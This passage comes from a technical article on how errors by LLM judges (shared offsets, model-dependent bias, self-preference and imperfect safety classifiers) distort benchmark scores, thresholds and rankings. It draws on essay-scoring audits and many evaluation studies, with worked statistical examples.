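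The flat prior may favor the model too much. Suppose the developer's earlier models had true averages of around 85, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tester expects the new one to come from the same distribution. Combining this with the score of 92 gives a best estimate of 90.1 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so the chance that the model falls short rises to 49%. Without the offset, that chance would still be about 0.1%, because the score would be precise enough to outweigh the earlier expectation.

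Metrologists deal with this problem by separating the required value from the acceptance limit, the measured value at which an item passes. According to an ISO/IEC guide on conformity assessment (2012), the choice of limit can balance the consumer's risk (accepting an item that should fail) against the producer's risk (rejecting one that should pass). To keep the chance of a wrong pass at or below 5% for any model that passes, the safety team would have to set the limit at 95.0, compared with 91.0 if there were no offset. The higher limit increases the risk to developers. A model with a true average of 93 should pass, but it would have only about a one in four chance of reaching 95.

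The offset also affects the pattern of mistakes. Suppose that five models all have a true average of 89, so that all of them should fail. Each has a 37% chance of scoring 90 or more, and on average 1.9 of the five will pass wrongly. That expected number is the same whether the models share a judge or each has its own, but the possible outcomes look very different:

| | All five pass | Some pass | None pass |
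|---|---|---|---|
| Five judges with independent offsets | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| One judge for all five | 28% | 18% | 53% |

With one judge, the five errors have a correlation of 9/9.4, or 0.96. If the judge is too lenient by more than a point or two, nearly every model just below the threshold passes, and if it is too strict, nearly every model just above the threshold fails. A regulator who sees five developers pass the same test might count five pieces of evidence that the industry is meeting the standard, when a single error could explain all five passes.

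The policy could avoid this problem by using a relative threshold, requiring the new model to score at least as high as a reference model graded by the same judge. The test would then be a comparison, and the uncertainty would return to 0.89 points. This only helps if there are good independent grounds for thinking the reference model is safe enough. It also requires the judge's offset to be about the same for both models.

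### Does swapping the judge change the ranking?

Researchers often rely on that assumption. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares different configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering, fixes one judge for all its experiments and uses paired statistical tests so that any remaining judge noise "cancels across configurations being compared". That is reasonable for an error that is the same for every configuration. To allow for one that is not, the additive model needs another term:

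y_mk = t_mk + c + d_m + e_mk

where d_m is the model-dependent error, the part of the judge's error that is specific to model m. The difference between the averages of A and B now contains d_A − d_B as well as the difference in true values. If every d_m were zero, all judges would rank the models in the same order, apart from noise.

On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that three different models came first depending on which of the five judges did the grading. Qwen tied for first when it judged itself but came last in the panel's consensus. On MindEval, four of the five judges produced identical rankings, so differences in rankings depend on the benchmark as well as the judge.

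In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges pick the better of two answers in 4,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. General leniency can't affect a choice between two answers, so this design removes the shared offset. Even so, the rank correlation between each judge's ranking of the nine systems and the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order.

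With only nine systems, random mistakes could produce correlations like these. The judges' scores for particular providers are more informative. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave Anthropic's systems 24.5 points more than human voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 100 and a tie as 50. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave them 10.4 points less than the voters did. The judges therefore differ from Arena users and from one another, but these figures don't establish who is right. GPT-6 Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor agreement.

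### Judges that rely on their own answers

One cause of model-dependent error is that a judge may not know the right answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They made the most accurate model from each provider a judge and used its answers as the answer key. Another model's judged accuracy was the share of questions on which it agreed with the judge. They subtracted the model's true accuracy from its judged accuracy to get the inflation for each pair of judge and model.

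The judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and deflated that of stronger ones. The reason follows from how agreement works:

inflation = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong

Suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 55 of those 80 right and 5 of the other 20, for a true score of 60. On the 15 questions that both get wrong, it picks the same wrong option as the judge 9 times. The judge therefore gives it 55 + 9 = 64 points, which is 4 too many. A stronger model gets 76 of the 80 right and 14 of the other 20, for a true score of 90, and picks the judge's wrong option 4 times. It receives 76 + 4 = 80 points, which is 10 too few. The measured gap between the models is 16 points instead of 30. A perfect model would also receive 80 points, while the judge would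 give itself 100.

Kim and colleagues also found that inflation was sometimes much greater for models from the judge's own provider, which fits their finding that models from the same provider are more likely to make the same mistakes. The overall pattern was the same on a second leaderboard of 349 models, where they used one judge for each model architecture.

This experiment is close to a worst case, because the judge had only its own answers to rely on. The judge for HLE-Diamond has a reference answer to compare with, so most of this effect should disappear there. The effect is more likely to matter when a judge has to work out for itself whether a proof is valid or code does what it should.

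### A frozen judge and successive agent versions

Software teams often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an AI agent is better than the old one. They may keep the judge and its prompt fixed, or frozen, so that any change in the score comes from the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) checked whether this works on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues where a project's tests show whether an agent has solved the problem. The study covered 35 published configurations of one coding agent on 250 issues. Three judges saw the issue and the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code), but not the tests.

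The judges accepted many patches that failed the tests, and the acceptance rate varied widely by agent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the median rate across agents was 66%, with a range of 7.5% to 95%. For GPT-6 Sol, the median was 40% and the range was 2% to 69%. Some of this variation could arise because agents fail on different issues. But when Li compared failed patches for the same issues, the judges still accepted those from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent on the same issues found the same association.

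A difference like this makes the grading error depend on the model. Suppose two versions both solve 60% of the issues, but the judge accepts 50% of the old version's failed patches and 60% of the new version's. The extra leniency applies to the 40% of issues that the new version fails, so the new version appears to be 0.4 × 10 = 4 points better.

Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before seeing the judges' verdicts, which gave 60 comparisons with three judges. The judged difference was wrong by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 points at worst. Errors of this size matter because half of the true differences were smaller than five points. In one upgrade of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of solved issues fell by 0.4 points on the tests, but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges.

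Li could detect an error specific to the versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons. With a simulated judge whose mistakes depended only on the issue and on whether the patch worked, such an error would have been detected in about 1% of comparisons. The effect on decisions was smaller. In eight comparisons the improvement was significant according to the judge but not the tests, and in three the reverse was true. These 11 disagreements are fewer than the simulated judge would have produced, probably because the newer version was usually stronger and the judges' bias favoured stronger agents.

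A grader bias that favors the weaker model can do more harm, because it can reverse the ranking. Li also looked at τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a check of the final database decides whether they succeeded. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol's grades put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

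The judge's explanations suggest a likely cause. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times in a typical successful conversation and GPT-4o did it far less, but the database check did not test for it. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. Those rejections may have been justified if success requires full compliance with the policy. But the benchmark's reference used a different standard, and because Claude broke the rule more often, the resulting error affected Claude much more than GPT-4o.

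The tests in SWE-bench are imperfect too. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and its verdicts differed from the test results on 23% of them. The rate was no higher for stronger agents, which makes it less likely that faulty tests explain the trend.

Kim and colleagues' judges penalised stronger models, while Li's judges were more likely to mark a failure as a success when it came from a stronger agent. The difference in tasks explains much of this contrast. A judge that relies on its own answer can't give credit for a correct answer it didn't find, but a judge that reads a patch may accept a faulty one because it looks competent. A tester who hasn't measured the error on the task at hand can't assume which model it favours.

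### Self-preference

The best-known model-dependent error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It is hard to measure because a judge may also give its own answers high marks when it is lenient with every model or when those answers are good.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with a checklist of criteria for each. For every judge and model, they calculated how far the judge's score was from a reference score, then subtracted the judge's average deviation over all 12 models. This removes the leniency, c, and leaves d_m.

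GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a scale of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. The error in the gap between two models can be larger, because the other model's score can be wrong too. GPT-5 gained 7.3 points relative to Gemma 3 27B when GPT-5 was the judge, and lost 18.3 when Gemma 3 4B was. But Llama 4 Maverick showed no preference for itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the gap between itself and GPT-5 by less than half a point. All these figures are relative to a majority vote of five of the judges, so they leave out any bias those five share.

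Clear criteria don't stop a grader from favoring its own output. On LiveCodeBench, where programs can check every criterion, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. But GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so this large ratio may correspond to a small error in the score.

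Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed the other difficulty, that answers differ in quality. Models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers, never including their own. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges, checking, for example, whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. Measured this way, the preference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and between 3.4 and 8.4 points across all four families. Judges tended to prefer text that they found more predictable. Allowing for this reduced the family effect by 61% in one statistical model, although this doesn't prove that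 predictability causes the effect.

Other results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong sign of self-preference among its frontier judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports none for three model families after allowing for question difficulty and answer quality. In Han and Kim's results, three of the five judges favoured their own provider's systems and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. Choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison is a sensible precaution, but GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's systems shows it does not guarantee equal treatment.

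### Which uses of a score suffer

Suppose that the model-dependent error has a standard uncertainty of 1 point for each model, is independent between models, and is the same on every benchmark. The variance of the difference between two suite averages then becomes

2σ²/K + 2σ_d² = 0.8 + 2 = 2.8

and its uncertainty rises from 0.89 to 1.67 points. More benchmarks reduce only the 0.8, so the uncertainty can never fall below √2, or 1.41 points. If A leads by two points, the chance that B is really better is now about 12% instead of 1%.

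One point is not a pessimistic assumption for the standard deviation of d_m. In the HealthBench results of Pombal and colleagues, the deviations for the 12 models have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2.3 with GPT-5 and 6.8 with Gemma 3 4B. Assuming that the error is the same on every benchmark may be pessimistic, though. Llama 4 Maverick overrated its own code on LiveCodeBench but gave its own answers relatively low scores on HealthBench, and averaging reduces errors that change from one benchmark to the next. If half of the variance of d_m came from such errors, the uncertainty of the difference would be 1.38 points with ten benchmarks and could fall to 1 point with many more.

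The table uses the simpler assumption and gives each error's contribution to the variance for ten benchmarks:

| Use of the suite average | Independent errors | Shared offset | Model-dependent error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model against a fixed threshold | 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 3.22 |
| Two models with the same judge | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Two models with different judges | 0.8 | 18 | 2 | 4.56 |

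The shared offset mainly distorts threshold tests, statements about absolute levels ("the model refuses 95% of harmful requests") and comparisons across judges. Rankings and upgrade decisions suffer mainly from model-dependent error. In the earlier threshold example, this error raises the chance of a wrong pass only from 26% to 27%.

A publisher that validates a judge therefore has to choose a check that suits how the judge's scores will be used. A high rank correlation with human graders is evidence that the model-dependent errors are small compared with the gaps between models, but it cannot reveal a shared offset. In Li's study, the judges' rankings of the 35 agents correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the tests, even though two of the three judges typically accepted about two thirds of the patches that failed them.

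## How large shared grader offsets are

The worked examples so far have assumed that the judge's offset has a standard uncertainty of 3 points on a 100-point scale. To check that figure, several judges must grade the same answers, so that differences between judges aren't confused with differences between answers. They must do so on several benchmarks, to show how much of each judge's error carries over from one to the next, and each benchmark needs human grades as a reference. Few studies meet all these conditions, and the one that comes closest uses student essays rather than answers from AI models.

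### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Educational researchers have long known that two examiners can rank essays in much the same order while one marks far more harshly. Sunkavalli applied their methods to language-model judges in an audit dated August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before the main data collection began.

The main part uses 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The essays respond to eight prompts, and each can earn up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The other part uses 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public corpus from a 2012 essay-scoring competition, with 350 from each of four sets. The 12 judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. One became unavailable before the English grading, so only 11 graded those essays. The study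 cost about $460 in model usage.

Severity is the average difference between a grader's scores and a reference grader's scores on the same answers. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average. The other eleven judges scored below it, by between 23 points and 189 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The gap between the most lenient and harshest judges is therefore 219 points, with a 95% interval of 212 to 226. On average, the twelve judges scored 88 points below the reference, and the standard deviation between judges was 64 points.

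The reference is weak because it is a single score per essay from websites that correct practice essays, and the corpus doesn't identify the people who gave the scores. If those people were generous, all the judges would look too harsh. But the spread between judges doesn't depend on the reference, because a different reference would shift every judge's offset by the same amount. The spread also persisted when the prompt or settings changed. The judges kept nearly the same order under an independently reworded Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89), and removing the deliberate randomness from their output shifted none of the 11 judges tested by more than 9 points.

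On a scale of 100, the standard deviation of 64 points becomes 6.4, more than twice the 3 points assumed earlier. For the example model that scores 92 against a threshold of 90, this larger uncertainty would raise the chance of a wrong pass from 26% to 38%, even after the tester corrected for the average judge's harshness.

### What a correlation leaves out

The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, which had an offset of −147 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but their average scores for the same essays differed by 149 points.

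An offset does not change a correlation, because a correlation compares each score with that grader's own mean, and the offset shifts both by the same amount. A judge that scored every item 189 points lower than the humans did would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

Another common measure, quadratically weighted kappa, does respond to an offset, because it penalises disagreements more heavily the further apart the two grades are. But it combines the offset with every other kind of disagreement. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a kappa of 0.36, though their offsets were −56 and −127 points. *Skewed Score* (2025) criticises the usual measures of agreement on similar grounds and proposes a regression model that estimates the graders' biases separately. If only the average offset is needed, it is simpler to report the mean difference next to the correlation,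 since both come from the same data.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of a judge. He or she estimated each judge's offset on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by kappa, which measures their agreement with humans, with and without the correction. The correction made sixteen pairs of judges change places. However, the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa, and randomly reassigned corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107 at the 95% level. Sunkavalli reports this as a null result and says the test could not have detected reversals smaller than about 0.11. The test does not show whether a judge's errors change the ranking of AI models.

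### Eight prompts with the same rubric

The eight Portuguese prompts can stand in for a suite of eight small benchmarks with a common judge. Sunkavalli splits the variance of a single score as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and prompt together | 245 | 1.0% |
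| Judge and essay together | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated grading | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The first two rows describe the essays. The other four describe the grading and can be used to test the additive model directly. The judge row gives σ_c², the variance of the part of a judge's offset that is the same for every prompt. The next row gives the variance of the part that changes from prompt to prompt, which is about a sixteenth as large.

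With one prompt of about 122 essays, each graded once, the variance due to grading is 4,048 + 245 + 3,471/122 + 1,877/122, or about 4,337. Its square root is 65.9 points. Averaging over all eight prompts divides every term except the first by eight, which lowers the square root to 63.9 points. If each prompt had its own independent offset of the same total size, the uncertainty of the average would be only 23.3 points. The additive model therefore fits these data very well, with a correlation of 0.93 between the grading errors on any two prompts.

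However, this is an easy test for the model because all eight prompts share a rubric, a language and a scale, whereas the benchmarks in a suite usually differ in at least one of these. Changing the rubric alone can shift a judge's severity. When 11 of the judges gave 125 of the same essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, the severity of some judges moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points.

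### Four essay sets with different rubrics

The English essays are a harder test. Each of the four sets has its own scoring guide and score range, and two trained raters had marked every essay independently. The table gives the offsets of five of the 11 judges from the mean of those two raters, as a percentage of each set's score range:

| Grader | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
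| Nova 2 Lite | −9.3 | −4.4 | −27.8 | −5.0 | −11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −23.4 | −8.0 | −31.6 | −1.1 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −23.6 | −15.9 | −27.9 | −6.4 | −18.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −25.2 | −12.2 | −38.9 | −8.2 | −21.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −42.3 | −26.7 | −31.9 | −24.5 | −31.4 |
| Mean of all 11 judges | −24.1 | −14.3 | −30.7 | −8.3 | −19.4 |

Every judge was too harsh on every set, but by very different amounts. Qwen3 32B had almost no offset on set 8, so a tester who assumed the same for set 7 would be wrong by more than 30 points. The judges' relative harshness also differed between the two languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge on the Portuguese essays but slightly milder than average on the English ones.

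An analysis of variance on the full table of 44 offsets separates what is common from what is specific:

| Part of the offset | Size, % of score range | Effect of averaging over more sets |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all judges and all sets | −19.4 | None |
| Specific to a judge, the same on every set | Standard deviation 4.4 | None |
| Specific to a set, the same for every judge | Standard deviation 9.9 | Shrinks |
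| Specific to one judge on one set | Standard deviation 4.3 | Shrinks |

For a suite with a single judge, the first two rows make up c and the last two behave like part of the independent error. If a tester drew one of these judges at random and averaged over four sets of this kind, the offset of the average would have a mean of −19.4 and a standard deviation of 7.0. With forty sets, the standard deviation would fall to 4.8, but the mean would stay at −19.4. So when benchmarks differ this much, averaging does reduce the spread, but the spread is the less important part of the problem.

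The judges look better when compared only with one another than when compared with humans, because the first and third rows are the same for every judge and drop out. About half of what remains stays the same for a given judge from set to set, so the errors on two sets have a correlation of about 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 for the Portuguese prompts.

These estimates are rough. Four sets are too few to estimate the spread between sets well, and removing Claude Haiku 4.5 lowers the standard deviation of the judge-specific part from 4.4 to 2.5. The judges' order also depended on the wording of the English guides, with a rank correlation of only 0.56 between the original wording and a paraphrase. Wording may also explain part of the common −19.4, because all the judges used the same condensed versions of the official scoring guides. If these were stricter than the raters had been in applying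 the full guides, every judge's scores would be lower.

Sunkavalli also found that the offset varied with essay quality on some sets and shifted with every new version of a judge. Using human-scored anchor essays removed the average offset but not the judges' other disagreements.

### Answers from AI models

These essays remain the best evidence on shared offsets because studies that grade AI models' answers usually lack human grades, a second benchmark or a second judge.

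Zhu and colleagues come close. Their five judges graded the same five models on MT-Bench and on MindEval, the benchmark of mental-health conversations, which is enough to calculate each judge's offset from the panel's mean on both. The table expresses it as a percentage of each benchmark's score range:

| Judge | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.4 | +16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.6 | −4.1 |
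| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.9 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7.4 | −5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −9.8 |

Llama was lenient on both benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and Claude were harsh on both, and the other two judges were lenient on one and harsh on the other. The correlation between the columns is about 0.5, as it was for the English essays, but five judges are far too few to conclude much from the match. The offsets are also about as large as those in the essay data. The table can't show anything like the −19.4, because an error common to all five judges can't be detected without human grades.

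In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. Ten runs of the same judge on the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on the metrics examined, compared with 0.100 to 0.221 between three judges. As judges of faithfulness, Mistral Large 3 gave a mean score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823, a gap that persisted across the answers.

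The largest crossed experiment, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), provides evidence about the model-dependent error but not the shared offset, which cancels when systems are compared. Nine judges made 350,000 judgements, scoring up to 59 AI systems on questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a specially screened set. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest difference that the benchmarks could reliably detect was still 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Working backwards through Anand's formula, we get a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.39 points for the model-dependent error. This is about 3% to 8% of the scale, compared with the 1% assumed in the previous section's example. The nine judges include a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, which probably makes the estimate too high for a panel of current models.

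Most of this error disappeared when the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately. But in these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

Position bias of this kind can also act as a shared offset. Among the judges in *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, but when every pair appeared in both orders, the share of its verdicts that went to the first position was 19 points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. If every benchmark in a suite always put the tested model's answer in the same position, a bias like this would enter every win rate, and repeating the judgments would not reveal it. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results largely removes the bias.

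The same study ranked its 21 judges by their agreement with the correct labels on three benchmarks. Eleven of them moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. The ranks exaggerate some of these moves, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench were so close that a difference of 0.01 in kappa could move a judge a place or two. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.465 on MT-Bench to 0.283 on JudgeBench, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.489 to 0.875. A publisher who validates a judge on one benchmark therefore has only weak evidence that it will be accurate on another.

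Comparisons with human graders show that even the direction of the offset depends on the task. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) had humans and a language model grade AI answers to essay questions from a professional finance exam, and the humans gave 5.6 points more on average. The model had instructions to be a "strict" grader, which may account for much of the gap. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found the opposite error when language models rated how relevant a passage is to a search query. They gave higher ratings than human annotators far more often than lower ones, for every model and dataset tested.

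### Safety judges against human labels

Safety benchmarks often measure the share of answers that a judge calls harmful. The judge's offset is the difference between that share and the share that human labelers call harmful in the same set of answers.

*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for AI models that take spoken input, compares its judge with human annotators on 500 answers. The annotators found 186 unsafe answers and the judge flagged 226, so the judge reported an unsafe rate of 45.2% instead of 37.2%, an offset of 8 points. It missed three unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless information on the same topic, so the error would recur on any benchmark where models refuse in this way.

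The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) erred in the opposite direction. Out of 270 answers labelled by two safety experts, it missed 26 harmful ones, often subtle ones, and wrongly flagged about 10 as harmful. Its reported rate of harm was therefore about 6 percentage points too low.

Two judges can also differ this much under identical instructions. During the development of *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. All 14 disagreements about full compliance went the same way, which is consistent with a difference in severity. The comparison had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was more accurate. GPT-4o is also one of the two judges in HELM Safety.

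*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared standard safety judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges substantially overstated how often attacks succeed.

Some checks find no problem. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Their agreement on unsafe compliance, measured by kappa, was 0.86 overall and above 0.8 in each language. A kappa of 0.86 means they disagreed on at most about 7% of the answers, so the offset is at most about 7 points. It could be much smaller, but we can't tell from kappa alone.

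Differences between judges can be the largest source of variance in safety verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance of verdicts on AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 categories of hazard. Differences between judges account for 43.8% of it, compared with 16.7% for the Portuguese essays. Another 16.7% of the AILuminate variance comes from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and this part shrinks as the number of answers grows.

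Some of these differences concern what counts as harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) applied seven safety judges to the same answers, and several of the judges each used the instructions of a different public benchmark. Their overall agreement was a kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Judges that follow different definitions measure different things, so their disagreement isn't purely grading error. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges also handle explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A suite that covers both may therefore not have a single offset.

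Individually, these checks suggest safety offsets of up to about 8 points in either direction. But each check uses human labels for a different set of answers, usually with a different judge. Measuring how much of a safety judge's offset is shared would require checking the same judge against human labels on several safety benchmarks, as Sunkavalli did with essays.

### Offsets in annotator pools

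The two trained raters of the English essays differed in average severity by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range. The standard deviation between the judges was 8 to 15 times that implied by the human pair. These figures do not establish that trained humans have almost no offset.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. We can write rater i's error as g + a_i, where g is common to everyone with the same training and a_i is specific to that rater. The difference between two raters is a₁ − a₂, which doesn't contain g. A gap of 0.8% therefore suggests that a_i is typically around 0.6%, but doesn't limit how large g could be. The reference score for the English essays is the mean of the two raters' scores, so it includes g. Some of the judges' −19.4 could therefore be leniency that the two raters shared.

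Measuring g requires a second, separately trained pool of annotators to mark the same answers. Published figures for the average difference between two such pools on AI answers are hard to find. The closest cases show differences in how people interpret a guideline and how they rank the answers.

One example comes from essay answers to the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners worked from the same regulation but did not calibrate their marking together. On three contested answers, one examiner gave only 1 or 2 marks and the other two gave more. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 sided with the two more generous examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano leaned towards the stricter reading, and only on two of the three answers. This is a small case, with 15 marks in the comparison. But if the exam board had employed only the two examiners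 who agreed, their marks would have matched on these answers, most judges would have confirmed them, and nobody would have noticed that the regulation allowed another reading.

The other case involves experts and crowd workers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowd workers rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. They fitted a statistical model that separates the quality of a summary from the severity of its raters, then compared the human estimates of quality with those from the seven largest of their 17 LLM judges. The rank correlation was 0.41 when they included all the human raters and 0.69 when they included only the experts, so the same judges look mediocre or fairly good depending on which people serve as the reference. But rank correlation compares only the order of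 the summaries, so these figures don't show how generously each group marked them on average.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected ratings from humans and language models on six benchmarks, using three response scales. The choice of scale substantially changed the absolute agreement between the humans and the models, even where the raters within each group were highly consistent with one another. A publisher that reports close agreement among its annotators has therefore measured the a_i, but it still needs to estimate the uncertainty of g. Without a second pool, that has to be a Type B estimate.

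## Errors that change with the quality being graded

In the additive model, a judge has the same offset on every benchmark. This doesn't hold for a judge that flags a few safe answers and misses a few harmful ones, because the size and even the direction of its error depend on how many of the answers are harmful. It also doesn't hold for a judge that scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low. The error still affects every benchmark the judge grades, but by different amounts.

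### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many safety judges give each answer one of two verdicts, harmful or safe. Let p be the true share of harmful answers in a benchmark. The judge's true-positive rate s is the probability that it flags a harmful answer, and its false-positive rate f is the probability that it flags a safe one. Flagged answers then consist of harmful ones, which contribute sp to the total, and safe ones, which contribute f(1 − p). The judge therefore reports a harm rate of

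q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction that reverses this relation to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is.

Suppose that s = 0.90 and f = 0.02, and that a very safe model gives 5 harmful answers out of 1,000. The judge flags 4.5 of the 5 on average, along with about 20 of the 995 safe ones. It reports a harm rate of 2.44% instead of 0.5%, and four out of five flagged answers are actually safe. If half of the answers are harmful, the judge catches 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 10, so it reports 46%. The error is

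q − p = f − (1 − J)p

where J = s − f, here 0.88. It is positive for small p, negative for large p, and zero at p = f/(1 − J) = 0.02/0.12, or about 17%.

| True harm rate | Reported harm rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | +2.0 |
| 0.5% | 2.44% | +1.94 |
| 5% | 6.4% | +1.4 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 46.0% | −4.0 |
| 90% | 81.2% | −8.8 |

The formula also applies when a judge grades answers as right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. The crossover depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. If the safety judge above made twice as many mistakes of both kinds, the error in its estimates would double but would still be zero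 at 17%.

An offset measured on one set of answers may not apply to another. The judge in *SARSteer* overstated the unsafe rate by 8 points, with a true-positive rate of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 13.7%. With the same two rates, it would overstate the unsafe rate by almost 14 points on a benchmark with no unsafe answers, but its estimate would be almost exactly right on one where 90% of answers were unsafe.

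A suite that mixes benchmarks with low and high rates of harmful answers combines errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time on two benchmarks of plain harmful requests and 49% of the time on a third that uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.02 reports 2.44%, 2.44% and 45.12%. The first two figures are too high and the third is too low, but their average, 16.67%, equals the true average.

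The judge's average matches the true average for this model only by coincidence, and the match ends as soon as the model changes. If the developer reduces the third rate to 9%, the true average falls to 3.33%, but the judge's average is 4.93%, which is 1.6 points too high. A tester who had compared the judge's average with human labels for the old model would have concluded that the judge had no offset, and the judge hasn't changed since then.

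The error also distorts comparisons between models. Subtracting one reported rate from another cancels the term f, but the remaining difference is only J times the true one. In the example, the true harm rate fell by 13.3 points and the reported rate fell by 11.7. Ratios are distorted much more when harm is rare. If one model's true rate is 1% and another's is 0.2%, the reported rates are 2.88% and 2.18%, so a rate that is five times as high appears to be about a third higher.

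### Two shared errors instead of one

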